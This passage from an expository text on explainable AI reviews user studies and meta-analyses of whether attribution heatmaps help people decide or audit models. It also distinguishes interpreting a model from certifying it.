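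Colin and colleagues also found that deletion scores were a poor guide to usefulness, and that some of the least useful methods had the best scores. Choosing a method by its deletion score alone is therefore risky. The finding doesn't show that faithfulness is unimportant, because deletion scores are an unreliable measure of it. Neither this experiment nor the one with the dog-breed classifier included LRP, so they don't show whether LRP's heatmaps would help people more.

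### Do explanations improve decisions?

Most user studies test whether an explanation helps people make a decision of their own, such as a diagnosis. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks. People who received an AI's prediction with an explanation outperformed people without help by 0.52 standard deviations. Their advantage over people who saw the prediction alone was only 0.09 standard deviations. If individual participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, this smaller advantage would be less than one point.

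Even this may be too high, because the advantage was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias but only 0.05 in those with the lowest, which Haag could not distinguish from zero. Attributions had an effect of 0.11, not significantly different from that of other kinds of explanation.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 23 of 34 studies found better diagnostic performance and four found no change. In one study, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with an AI system that included SmoothGrad heatmaps. Much of such a gain could come from the AI's prediction rather than the heatmaps, so the choice of comparison group matters. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* separates the effects of predictions and explanations by having clinicians make estimates alone, then with predictions, and finally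 with explanations as well. AI support reduced their errors, but adding explanations did not significantly change how much they relied on the model or said they trusted it.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, compare a person and an AI working together with a stricter baseline, whichever of the two does better alone. In their re-analysis of 74 studies, teams with explanations scored 0.31 standard deviations below this baseline when participants never learned the right answers. When participants did learn them, teams scored 0.30 above it, although the uncertainty range includes zero. Feedback could help because it teaches people when the AI is reliable. But only ten of the studies gave any feedback, and none varied it experimentally, so the difference may have other causes.

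These results are compatible with Haag's small positive effect, because an explanation can slightly improve the decisions of someone who already sees the AI's prediction, while the person and the AI together can still do worse than the AI alone.

Making explanations more convincing doesn't seem to help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of the participants who saw only predictions were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations from a language model and lower with explanations written to persuade.

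### Why results differ between tasks

Müller reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps and found mixed results. Of the 47 studies with a comparison group that saw no heatmaps, 55% reported a benefit, 70% no effect and 30% harm. The figures overlap because a study could find different effects under different conditions. The task mattered more than the attribution method, which made surprisingly little difference.

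A heatmap shows where the evidence is, so it helps most when people need to know the location. Heatmaps helped most consistently when people were looking for faults in a model, as in the husky task. They rarely helped people classify images themselves. With everyday objects, people could already see what was in the picture. When they had to estimate someone's age, they knew where to look but not how to judge the age from the wrinkles.

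Colin and colleagues similarly explain the fox result by noting that a heatmap may highlight an animal's ears without showing whether the network is responding to their shape or width. They found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

An explanation must also give people information they don't already have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyses two experiments in which explanations helped people spot deceptive texts but hardly helped them judge whether a text was positive or negative. In the second task, the explanations added little useful information to what people could already work out for themselves.

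Heatmaps can also make a wrong prediction more believable. According to Müller, people tend to assume the AI is right if the heatmap highlights a sensible part of the image. In one study, this led medical experts to diagnose disease in healthy patients. Heatmaps therefore helped people making their own decisions mainly when the AI was right, while people checking the AI usually benefited more when it was wrong.

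Haag's meta-analysis left out studies in which people had to predict a model's answers, so the small average effect it found doesn't contradict the husky result or the horse case. There is better evidence that heatmaps help people examine a model than that they help people make decisions with it.

Even when examining a model, the user needs to check what the heatmap suggests. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends explanations of this kind as a source of hypotheses for scientists to test, even if they describe the model only approximately. Developers can look for faults in the same way. If the heatmap for a horse picture highlights a copyright tag, a developer can paste the tag into other pictures and see whether the network now classifies them as horses.

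### Interpretation and certification

Samek and colleagues distinguish interpreting a model, which means explaining its predictions for the available inputs, from certifying it, which requires checking its behaviour on every possible input. Interpretation may reveal a faulty strategy that the model uses on the available inputs.

In the shoe shop example, suppose that every shop on record has more left shoes than right ones. IG from zero then gives all the credit to the right shoes in every shop, and a user might conclude that left shoes never matter. A shop with two left shoes and three right ones would prove this wrong. The network's formula shows that the number of pairs can never exceed the number of left shoes in any shop, recorded or not. For non-negative inputs, h1 equals x1 and h2 is never negative, so f = max(0, h1 − h2) can't be greater than x1.

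More heatmaps would not be enough to show that a model's strategy is sound, because a faulty strategy can produce the same explanation. Samek and colleagues therefore suggest further steps for models that have to be safe. These might include formal verification, which means proving mathematically how a model behaves.
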